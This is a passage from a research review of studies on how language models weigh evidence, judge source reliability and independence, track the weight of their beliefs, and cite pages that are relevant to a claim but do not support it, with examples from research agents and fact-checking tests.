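A control that Mai and colleagues ran for another purpose partly answers this objection. They gave the larger group a slightly worse record, with 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones against 9 and 4. The smaller group now scores higher under Laplace's rule, by 0.667 to 0.654, yet the four models they tested chose the smaller group in only 22% to 35% of runs. But the margin is so thin that the larger group would score higher again, by 0.633 to 0.632, if the reader's starting expectation of 50% counted as six observations instead of two.

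Comparing two of the paper's other results gives more convincing evidence. When both groups had 13 statements, but 69% of one group's deeds and 54% of the other's were good, GPT-4o chose the better-behaved group in 70% of runs. When the shares of good deeds were equal and one group had twice as many statements, it chose that group in 95% of runs. By Laplace's rule, the better behaviour raises the estimated probability of a good deed by 0.133, and the extra statements raise it by only 0.012. The other three models also reacted more to the number of statements than to the difference in behaviour, though for Llama the gap was small (83% against 80%). So the models probably give volume too much weight on the community task, though the main result doesn't establish this. On the investment task the same comparison is less clear, and GPT-5.2 shows the opposite pattern.

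The objection from Laplace's rule doesn't apply to the conspiracy task, because the task doesn't compare a large sample with a small one. But it still depends on 4 being the right rating, which is debatable. Three competitors who stay at the same place and then all raise their prices would interest a competition authority, and people also rated the connections above 4 on average.

As a control, one version of the stories includes direct evidence of the connection. Records show that the coworker influenced the promotion committee and that the owners agreed on the price increases during their stay. GPT-5.2 gave a rating of 6.98 with these records and 6.24 with only the suggestive timing. GPT-4o and Llama also rated the indirect evidence less than one point below the direct evidence, while Qwen2.5-14B rated it about two points below. All four models gave ratings under 3 when the order of events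 counted against a connection. They can therefore tell evidence for a connection from evidence against it, but three of them make little distinction between direct and indirect evidence.

### Reminders and internal features

Mai and colleagues then tried to correct three of the open models. For the two choice tasks, they added a reminder to calculate each option's share of positive statements, choose the option with the higher share and ignore the totals. For the conspiracy task, they reminded the models to give alternative explanations, present evidence for and against, and acknowledge uncertainty.

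Mai and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity directly, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that describes a model's internal activity in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by the words that activate it most. The team measured how the reminder changed each feature's activity and took the ten features that changed most. They then removed the reminder and added a scaled-down version of those ten changes to the model's activity as it wrote its answer.

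| Model | Chose the smaller group: original | With reminder | With altered features | Conspiracy rating: original | With reminder | With altered features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B-IT | 17% | 25% | 35% | 5.94 | 4.90 | 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 50% | 57% | 4.14 | 3.44 | 3.80 |
| Gemma-2-9b-IT | 11% | 24% | 32% | 5.12 | 3.80 | 4.04 |

Both methods moved the models toward the study's baselines. But in the reminders, as in the evidence-only prompt from the study of students' sensor data, the researchers asked for much of what they then measured. More surprisingly, Llama still chose the larger group in 75% of runs after reading that the totals were irrelevant. Some of this may be miscounting, since the model has to decide which behaviors count as good deeds, including unclear cases such as a songbird listening to the news.

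The results for the altered features are harder to interpret, because an intervention that made the model choose at random would also move it toward an even split. Adding a random vector of the same size left Llama's choices almost unchanged, at 15%, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. However, altering ten randomly selected features by the amount the reminder had changed them raised Llama's figure from 17% to 29%, about two-thirds of the effect of the ten chosen features. On the conspiracy task, the random features produced a little under half the effect. The intervention has an effect, but the evidence that these particular features cause the error is limited. Larger changes also damaged the answers, and at five times the chosen strength, about a third of Llama's responses were invalid.

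### Recognising the better source without following it

In the community task, a model has to notice for itself that the shares are equal. A model might also notice a relevant fact and then not use it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, built a benchmark of 500 fictional scenarios to separate these two failures and tested 13 models on it. Their main test exchanges the histories of two sources:

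1. The model reads about something like a reference binder, which is in either the upper or the lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its place at 10:00. Two sources later disagree about where it is.
2. The text describes how each source has done before. The source that reports the upper cabinet was right in 7 of 8 earlier cases, and the one that reports the lower cabinet in 4 of 8.
3. One request asks the model which source has the better history. A separate request, which doesn't include the model's earlier answer, asks which cabinet the evidence supports better at 14:00.
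4. The researchers exchange the two histories, change nothing else and ask both questions again.
5. They take the share of scenarios in which the model chose the lower cabinet after the exchange and subtract the share in which it did so before.

A model scores 100 points if it always sides with the source that has the better history, and 0 if its choices don't depend on the histories. The table shows results for seven of the models on the 300 most closely controlled scenarios. The last column shows the average change in the model's choice when two reports come from separate original records instead of one shared record.

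| Model | Recognised the better source | Effect of exchanging histories | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol both identify the more reliable source almost perfectly. But swapping the sources' histories always changed GPT-6 Sol's choice and never changed Qwen3.8-27B's. A test that only asked which source was more reliable would have missed this difference.

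The recognition scores overstate some models' ability to compare sources, because they cover only cases where one source was better. When the histories were equal, Qwen3.8-27B recognised the tie in at most 3% of cases, while GPT-6 Sol did so in 99%. But poor recognition doesn't explain the missing effect. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis for Qwen3.5-27B using only scenarios where it had identified the better source both times, and the effect remained at 0.7 points.

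### Why these scores have no single right answer

The column for exchanged histories is not a ranking. Zhang and colleagues deliberately give no correct answer to the question about the cabinet, because the scenario leaves open how likely it is that someone moved the binder after 10:00.

Suppose the trusted record put the binder in the upper cabinet. With two options, a source that is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can be ignored, while a source that is right 7 times in 8 has a ratio of 7. A reader who is 95% sure that nobody moved the binder starts with odds of 19 to 1 for the upper cabinet. If the better source reports the lower cabinet, those odds fall to about 2.7 to 1, so the reader still chooses the upper cabinet and scores 0 on the exchange. A reader who is only 70% sure starts at about 2.3 to 1, so the same report makes them switch to the lower cabinet and they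 score 100, although both readers reasoned correctly.

The forced choice also hides changes in confidence. The reader who scored 0 became much less sure about the upper cabinet, but the test records only which cabinet they chose.

Some effects are wrong under any assumptions, though. Paragraph order has no bearing on where the binder is, but reordering the paragraphs without changing the times of any events changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points. The sources' histories had barely affected this model's choices.

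Independence needs the same care, because it should change the choice only at some starting odds. Suppose one report has a likelihood ratio of 4, so two independent reports have a ratio of 16 and two copies of the same report still have 4. If the odds against the reported answer start at 3 to 1, a single report is enough to make that answer more likely than not, so independence doesn't affect the choice. At 10 to 1, two independent reports are enough but two copies aren't. At 20 to 1, even two independent reports aren't enough.

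This may explain GPT-6 Sol's effect of 0.7 points, which need not mean that the model fails to understand independence. In that part of the benchmark, either both sources had been right in 7 of 8 earlier cases or both had been right in 4 of 8. GPT-6 Sol's choices depended almost entirely on this track record (an effect of 94.3 points). If it treated one report from a good source as sufficient and gave no weight to any number of sources at chance level, then whether the sources were independent could not affect its choices.

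GPT-5.4's 70.2-point effect of independence is an average over good sources and sources no better than chance. Even if independence changed every choice with good sources, it must have shifted choices by at least about 40 points with chance-level ones. That shift is hard to defend, because reports from chance-level sources provide no evidence even when they are independent.

### What copies did to the models' choices

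Another part of the benchmark is more like the ten news reports, and here some of the effects do have a right answer. A messenger first passes on one record, then repeats it. Next, a second messenger passes on the same record, and finally a separate record instead. The messengers add no observations of their own, so only the separate record is new evidence.

| Model | Same messenger repeats the report | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
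|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |

Each figure is the change in percentage points from the step before. The first two columns should be zero, and for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B they nearly are. Claude Opus 4.7 partly counted copies as new evidence. GPT-6 Sol became less likely to accept a report when the same messenger repeated it, which is also a mistake unless repetition is a reason for suspicion. All four models reacted most to the separate record, so GPT-6 Sol's result of 0.7 points in the other design doesn't show that it ignores independence in general.

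These scenarios specify which record each message comes from. Journalists often don't disclose that a report copies a press release, so models will probably do worse with real search results.

### What restating the facts changed

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a different prompt would lead models to use facts they had recognised. They gave three Qwen models each scenario in its original form and with each of four additions: irrelevant text, a restatement of the relevant facts in prose, the same facts organised as a ledger, and the ledger followed by a weighting principle. The principle was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence and the time of events, without counting repeated reports as independent or relying on the order of the text.

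| Effect of exchanging histories | Original | Irrelevant text | Facts restated | Ledger | Ledger and principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts added no information, but it made the two larger models respond to the sources' histories. Organising the facts as a ledger added little. The principle had by far the largest effect, as one would expect if the models had the information but no settled way of applying it. The smallest model never responded to history, but the principle increased its response to a separate record from 36.2 points with the ledger alone to 58.2.

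A larger effect doesn't necessarily mean the models reasoned better, because these choices have no correct answer. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record of where the binder was at 14:00, the three models were right every time in every version, which left no room for improvement. Some changes were clearly unwelcome. With the principle, Qwen3.5-27B became 17.2 points less likely to accept a report when the same messenger repeated it, although a copy should make no difference. In the original version, the effect was only 1.2 points.

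Irrelevant text alone reduced that model's sensitivity to paragraph order from 41.8 to 16.0 points. Comparing only the original and final prompts would have made this improvement look like an effect of the principle.

### When a summary replaces the record

A source that was right in 7 of 8 cases and one that was right in 70 of 80 have the same success rate, but the longer history should be harder to overturn. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep track of this difference. This matters in practice because a system that runs for a long time may replace what it has read with a shorter summary.

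Li and colleagues used coin tosses, where Laplace's rule gives the exact answer for someone who starts with no view about the coin. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a 0.5 probability of heads on the next toss. If that toss is heads, the probability rises to 0.6 in the first case but only to 0.512 in the second. They call the prediction the content of a belief. The belief's weight is the number of new tosses it is equivalent to.

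To measure weight, they gave a model some evidence, added new tosses that pointed one way or the other, and looked at how far its prediction moved. The formula is

w = m × a / S,

where m is the number of new tosses, a is how closely the final prediction still follows the share of heads in the old evidence, and S is how closely it follows the share in the new. For a perfect reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64.

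The old evidence came in several forms. A shown record lists every toss in order. A summary gives only the numbers of heads and tails, which a perfect reasoner would treat as the same evidence. A stated rate is a source's report of the probability of heads, given with a description of how accurate that source has been. The researchers asked either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the probability that the next toss would be heads. The first answer should be 100 times the second.

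The table gives the weight of 64 tosses in four of the nine open models they tested. Every figure should be 64.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave the same 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when they were presented as a record, and between 9 and 151 when they were presented as a summary. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. Telling models always to trust summaries less would not correct these errors, because models sometimes give summaries too little weight and sometimes too much.

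The weight models gave to a stated rate depended just as much on the question. Llama-3.1-8B kept the stated rate whatever the new tosses showed when it was asked about the next 100 tosses, but treated the same rate as worth 54 observations when it was asked about the next toss. Of the six models tested this way, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the source's claim from the start and dropped it if the tosses contradicted it, as someone who doubted the source would.

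Li and colleagues propose that the models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out its weight each time from the text they are given. Their best support comes from a test in which three of the models reasoned in writing before answering. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then had a weight of 58 to 67, whether they were presented as a record or a summary. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, though Claude's reasoning step cannot be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

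Coin tosses are unusually easy to summarise, because two numbers contain everything that matters. Suppose a research agent reads the ten news reports and notes that "several sources point to a sale". The note doesn't record that the reports share one press release, so an agent relying on it later can't work out how much weight they deserve. If the note listed the sources and where each got its information, the agent could at least recount the independent ones.

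## Citations that are relevant but do not establish the claim

A research agent can change a claim or lose track of its sources when it takes notes, and it may rewrite the same information several times before anyone reads it. The finished report can then cite a real, relevant page for a claim the page doesn't establish.

### How a trade agreement becomes a wheat sale

The table follows one page, a ministry's announcement of the trade agreement, through an agent's work on the wheat question.

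| Step | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The company's name, the mill's name, "40,000 tonnes wheat sale March" | The query already contains every detail of the eventual answer |
| Search result | "The two countries agreed to expand grain trade. Lower duties will help grain companies sell wheat to foreign mills." | No page names both firms, so the search engine returns the closest match |
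| Note on the page | "Under the agreement, grain companies sell wheat to foreign mills at a lower duty." | A hope for the future has become a current practice |
| Merged summary | "In March, grain companies sold large amounts of wheat to foreign mills under the agreement." | The month comes from the export totals and "large" from the minister's remark |
| Final sentence | "In March, the company sold the mill 40,000 tonnes of wheat under the trade agreement," with a link to the announcement | The two names and the amount come from the question |

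Someone who compared each row only with the one above it might accept most of these changes, but the announcement names neither of the firms in the last row and mentions no amount or sale. The agent adds the linking premise in pieces, so the premise never appears in writing. If the agent then writes the final sentence from the merged summary alone, it cannot tell that the announcement was about future trade unless it has kept a record of which passage supports each claim.

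### Four ways a citation can fail

| Failure | Example for the wheat answer | Does the link work? | Is the page on the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page does not exist | An invented address on the ministry's website | No | – |
| The page is off the subject | A recipe for wholemeal bread | Yes | No |
| The page is on the subject but does not support the claim | The announcement of the trade agreement | Yes | Yes |
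| The page supports a weaker claim | A report that the company and the mill were negotiating over 40,000 tonnes for March | Yes | Yes |

A link check tests whether the cited page opens, and a topic check tests whether the page and the claim are about the same subject. Neither tests whether the page supports the claim, so both miss the last two failures. Even a statement by the company that it sold the mill nothing in March would pass both checks. Topic checks are especially weak for research agents because the search engine has already selected the pages by topic.

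A page that supports a weaker claim can also mislead a person who opens it, because it contains most of the cited claim, including the names and the amount, and may differ by only a verb. The copper headline, for example, replaced "hopes" with "expects".

Links to nonexistent pages are the easiest citation failure to measure and fix. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links cited by ten commercial models and agents. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Rao and colleagues concluded that those pages probably never existed, though some may have existed without being archived.

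They then gave three newer models a link-checking tool and let them correct their own citations. The share of broken links, which had ranged from 4.9% to 16.0%, fell below 1% for all three. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A working link does not show that the page supports the claim.

### Improper links in STORM

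An early study of machine-written articles, *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), introduced STORM, a program that researches a topic online and writes a long article with citations. The study found that inventing pages was not the main problem. GPT-4 wrote the articles, and a small model judged that the cited passages supported about 85% of the sentences.

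One of the researchers then read all the unsupported sentences in ten articles. Some were in fact supported, some lacked a citation, and some were fragments the software had split off wrongly. The most common problem among the rest was what Shao and colleagues call improper inferential linking. For example, an article on the Hawaiian town of Lahaina said that religion had remained the most important part of life there throughout its history, but the cited page discussed religion in Hawaiian life without mentioning Lahaina. The other problems were inaccurate paraphrases and irrelevant sources, such as a guide to video-game settings cited in an article on LK-99, a material once claimed to be a superconductor.

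Ten experienced Wikipedia editors also reviewed STORM's articles. They mentioned digressions and links between unrelated sources 11 times in their comments. One editor objected that an article linked a typhoon to climate change, and wrote that such links need a source that states them explicitly.

The editors compared STORM with a simpler program that did less research. They rated STORM's articles as better organised (4.00 against 3.25 out of 7), but no easier to verify (3.80 against 3.85). Shao and colleagues suggest that having more material creates more chances to connect unrelated things. The sample was small (ten articles) and the model, GPT-4, is old, but later studies have also found that models can find relevant pages and still write claims those pages don't support.

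### How often cited pages support the claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured the gap between relevance and support in the citations of 14 models. They ran each model in their own research agent, so the results may not match those of the model developers' research products. Their software extracted every cited sentence from the reports, checked whether the link worked, and fetched the cited page. A model judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it.

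The last column of the table is the share of citations that were on topic minus the share that supported the claim. This is the smallest possible share of citations that were relevant but did not support the claim.

| Model | Link worked | Page on topic | Page supported the claim | On topic but unsupported (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 18.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 22.2% |
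| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 48.5% |

GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links and nearly the most relevant pages, but fewer than half of its citations supported the claim. Ranking the models only by link reliability and page relevance would place it far too high.

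The software may have made the models look worse than they are. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A model that wrote three sentences of its own and then one sentence from a source could therefore fail three times for claims it never attributed to that source. The number of reports is also unclear. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 research questions, but the shares of questions on which models produced valid citations, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions, though all of them are possible with 30.

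Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches and page visits, two of the models could make. The share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the claim fell from 78.6% with at most 2 calls to 45.9% with 10 and 16.7% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% with 2 calls to 57.9% with 150. Over 92% of the pages remained on topic throughout. The researchers think support fell because the models were overloaded with information. Another possible reason is that a model with more material makes more specific claims, which are harder to support.

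Language models may benefit more from reading more of each source than from reading more sources. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, on 63 research questions taken from scientific papers. For each question, the model wrote a short report with citations, using either the papers cited in the original paper or papers found by a search program. Chaganti also varied how much of each paper the model saw, from 400 characters (roughly 60 words) to 1,500. A program trained to detect entailment then judged whether the cited papers supported the claims.

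| Characters shown per paper | Claims supported, authors' own sources | Claims supported, sources found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36.7% | 44.6% |
| 800 | 51.3% | 55.4% |
| 1,200 | 52.4% | 57.2% |
| 1,500 | 58.0% | 58.1% |

The model's claims were no better supported when it was given the original authors' sources than when it used sources found by search. With only 400 characters of each paper, support was lower with the original authors' sources, and with 1,500 characters it was almost the same. But the reports based on search cited only about 40% of the papers the original authors had used, however much of each paper the model was given. An agent can therefore cite the right sources without representing them correctly, and vice versa.

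The highest score, 58%, may not be the model's limit, because Chaganti tested no more than 1,500 characters and support was still rising for the authors' own sources. A second judging program also found that support rises as more text is shown, but no people checked the claims.

### Which step introduces the error

A score for the finished report can't show whether the mistake was in the note, the merged summary or the final sentence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines these steps in three open-source research systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents combine the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter agent that drafts the chapters.

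Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output only with what that agent had received. If an orchestrator accurately copied a false note and its citation, the mistake belonged to the researcher that wrote the note. A model judge checked sampled sentences from 20 research tasks and sorted the mistakes into four types:

- Hallucination: the agent's input does not fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the input supports the sentence, but only with material that had no citation.
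- Uncited output: the agent had citations for the sentence but left them out.
- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some of the citations that the sentence needs but not all of them.

"Hallucination" here covers more than inventing facts from nothing. Every change in the wheat example that goes beyond the previous text would count.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
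| Passages copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of all pages from a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter draft | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The figures are the shares of sampled sentences or passages that contain a mistake. Agents that worked on one page at a time made few mistakes, while most of those that combined several pages made many. Model quality also matters, since AI-Q uses a much weaker model for its researcher than for its orchestrator. But MS-Agent's one-page summaries, the most accurate output in the table, came from GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in that system. Combining pages therefore seems hard in itself, although the study did not test this by using the same model for every job.

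They then traced errors in the finished reports back to their origin, starting with citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that have a supporting one. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator, even though it made fewer mistakes per sentence than the agents that supplied it. Many of those agents' mistakes never reached the report.

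Low citation recall doesn't always mean the claims are unsupported. Hallucinations were about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. Combining these shares with citation recall suggests that roughly 13%, 8% and 88% of the sentences needing a citation contained a hallucination. By this measure, MS-Agent did slightly better than AI-Q, despite having half the citation recall. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited internal notes instead of web pages, so their claims are hard to check but not necessarily wrong.

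These estimates are probably too low because the tracing stopped at the first error it found. If a researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator copied it without a citation, the study recorded only the missing citation. The judge's labels are also uncertain, since they matched human labels for only 76% of the 50 sentences compared.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. They either gave the orchestrator passages copied from the cited pages instead of the researchers' notes, or told it not to use information without a citation. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the first change and 69.6% with the second. The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the true improvement could be much smaller. Still, the first result is consistent with the notes having distorted the pages' content.

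### Sourcing and opinion in AI news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) measured, among other things, whether cited sources supported the claims in answers from AI assistants that people use for news. In May and June 2025, the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered the same 30 news questions for each of 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, and were asked to use each broadcaster's material where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers.

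Significant sourcing problems appeared in 31% of the answers, with rates of 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot. These problems also include missing sources and unverifiable sourcing claims, so 31% isn't the rate at which real pages failed to support the claims.

The journalists also judged whether each answer distinguished fact from opinion. In one answer, about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical Radio France segment as a factual source. Its link for the segment led to a video from another news organisation that contained none of the information in the answer. Gemini also stated as fact an interpretation of the gesture that it had taken from Wikipedia, which attributed it only to "some media outlets".

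Peter Archer of the BBC told Borchardt (2025) that the same four assistants had also confused opinion with fact in an earlier BBC audit.

### Exact quotations that do not establish the answer

If an answer comes with an exact quotation, a reader can at least be sure that the model didn't invent the words. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) tested whether such quotations also establish the answers. It used made-up public records for 16 fictional companies, including filings, job advertisements and interviews, and 128 questions about facts that companies often keep private, such as whether the company was preparing to raise money from investors. Across the 16 companies, 1,842 questions had an answer that could be scored.

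Four models received each company's whole record, with instructions to answer only from the record, quote it exactly, and reply that the answer was undetermined if the evidence was insufficient. In the table, an answer is quote-backed if all its quotations appear word for word in the cited record. Precision is the share of quote-backed answers that were right, excluding those the scoring program could not resolve. For the last column, judges who did not know the correct answers read the cited records and decided whether the citation established the model's answer.

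| Model | Answers given | Quote-backed: right / wrong / unresolved | Precision | Right quote-backed answers that the citation established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 54 / 20 / 23 | 73% | 35 of 54 (65%) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 508 | 156 / 158 / 83 | 50% | 42 of 156 (27%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 307 | 90 / 93 / 50 | 49% | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 345 | 98 / 78 / 28 | 56% | 3 of 98 (3%) |

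Precision overstates how useful these answers are, because it counts right answers even when their quotations are irrelevant. Only 47% of Gemini's resolved quote-backed answers were both right and established by the citation. For the other three models, the figure was between 2% and 15%. Gemini did best partly because it attempted so few questions.

Many of the right answers were probably guesses. Most companies aren't about to be bought, and companies seldom announce that nobody is buying them, so "no" is usually correct but hard to establish. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 479 times, more than twice as often as the best of the four models. One answer was that no funding round was being prepared, with a quoted sentence about the previous year's accounts as evidence. The quotation was genuine and about the company's finances, but it didn't rule out a funding round.

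The models also used quotations to support wrong answers. On a set of questions for which "no" was both the usual and the correct answer, 40 of Mistral's answers with exact quotations were wrong and 32 were right.

Al Ameen then added 64 articles that stated 363 of the facts in plain prose. Among correct answers backed by a quotation, the share whose quotation established the answer rose to 90% for Gemini, 74% for Mistral and Gemma, and 48% for Llama. The models were therefore much better at choosing a quotation when the records contained direct evidence than when they contained only indirect evidence or none.

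The companies are fictional, and Al Ameen was comparing the models with his own program. But the judgements about the quotations seem reasonably consistent, since a second judge agreed on whether the citation established the answer in 109 of 120 cases chosen at random from the original test.

### Sources that corroborate and sources that contribute

Al Ameen points out that a language model produces the answer and the quotation together, and nothing in this process makes the answer follow from the quotation. The cited page may not be where the model got its answer, though people often assume it is. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish two relations that people call attribution. A source is corroborative if it supports the output, and contributive if it influenced the model to produce that output.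 They mainly discuss contributive sources in a model's training data, but the distinction also applies to the pages an agent reads.

In the wheat example, the trade agreement contributed to the answer but doesn't corroborate it. Conversely, a model might remember the sale from its training, answer that it took place, and then find the contract and cite it. The contract corroborates the answer, but the model would have given the same answer without it. This probably explains some of the earlier result, in which models answered from memory and a source document still supported their answers.

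Readers who want to know whether the sale took place need a corroborating source. If the contract is genuine, it doesn't matter to them how the model reached its answer. But developers who want to correct a false answer need to know what contributed to it, because removing the trade agreement from the search results won't help if the answer came from the model's memory.

Readers can know exactly how a source contributed to an answer even when the source does not support it. Al Ameen's own program extracts facts from the records and applies fixed rules to them, so anyone can retrace how it reached an answer. Asked for one company's total headcount, it found a statement that around 400 of the team would receive revised salary letters and answered 400. The company had 450 employees. The program had read the sentence correctly and recorded its reasoning, but the sentence gave only the number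 of people receiving letters.

To test whether a page contributed to a model's answer, a researcher can remove the page and ask the model again. If the answer changes, the page probably mattered; otherwise, the answer may have come from the model's memory or another page. To test whether the page corroborates the claim, the researcher can instead give someone only that page and ask whether the claim follows from it.

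Al Ameen proposes asking the models each question again with only the quotation they cited, and counting how many answers no longer follow. This test would need a comparison in which the models answer without a quotation. Otherwise, a model that always guesses "no" would repeat its answer, and the quotation would appear to have supported it.

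## Testing whether a model notices that direct evidence is missing

Removing a page and asking the model again can show whether the page contributed to an answer. It can also show whether the model notices that direct evidence is missing, for instance when the page removed is the signed contract for the wheat sale.

### The same question with different evidence

The tester asks a model the same question in two separate conversations, first with a packet of documents that contains direct evidence and then with a packet of the same size that lacks it. A model that answers "yes" and then "not established" has responded to the direct evidence. If it answers "yes" both times, the direct evidence made no difference to its verdict. A model that answers "not established" both times looks careful in the second conversation, but it overlooked the direct evidence in the first.

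*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier versions of this test. Atanasova and colleagues removed pieces of information from the evidence for a claim and checked whether fact-checking models recognised that the rest was insufficient. The models' performance depended on what was missing. Joren and colleagues labelled the text retrieved for each question as sufficient or insufficient to answer it. When the text was insufficient, large models tended to answer instead of abstaining (declining to give a definite answer). Small models abstained or made mistakes even when the text was sufficient.

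### What two models did without the evidence

The same group ran a larger test of this kind in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). It used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Each claim comes with a reference label and with questions and answers that annotators wrote from web sources. Of the 300 claims, 105 were labeled supported, 105 refuted, 45 "not enough information" and 45 "conflicting evidence".

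Each claim had two packets, usually of eight passages each. The "sufficient" packet contained the annotators' questions and answers for that claim, plus enough passages from other claims to fill it. The "withheld" packet contained only passages from other claims. The researchers chose these passages because they shared words with the claim, but left out any whose own claim was nearly the same. In the prompt, they instructed the models to use only the packet, not to fill gaps from memory, and to answer "not enough information" if evidence was missing or partial.

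The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5. Definite verdicts here include "conflicting evidence".

| | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Definite verdicts with the sufficient packet | 203 of 300 | 146 of 300 |
| Definite verdicts with the withheld packet | 43 of 300 | 21 of 300 |
| Of these, same verdict as with the sufficient packet | 33 | 17 |
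| Of these, same as the reference label | 27 | 17 |

Both models usually abstained when the evidence was missing, but the 9B model gave a definite verdict on one claim in seven. These verdicts were not random. Supported and refuted claims each make up 35% of the sample, so random "supported" or "refuted" verdicts would match the label in about 15 of 43 cases and 7 of 21.

Pavlíček and colleagues infer from the matches that the substitute passages often did bear on the claims. That is possible, but answering from memory would produce the same pattern. The claims are real and the collection is public, so the models may have seen the fact-checks in training, and telling a model not to use memory doesn't remove what it has learned. The researchers don't count every definite verdict as an error because, as they note, Joren and colleagues found that models without sufficient context are often right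 by answering from memory. The models could also have guessed from a claim's wording, since claims that sound absurd are often false. Of the 9B model's 43 verdicts, 32 were "refuted".

The repeated verdicts also don't show whether a model answered from memory or relied on a substitute passage. A model that answered from memory would give the same verdict with both packets, but a model that relied on a substitute passage might too, because the sufficient packets probably contained some of the same substitutes. Giving the models the claims with no passages would help, because any definite verdicts in that run could not have come from a passage.

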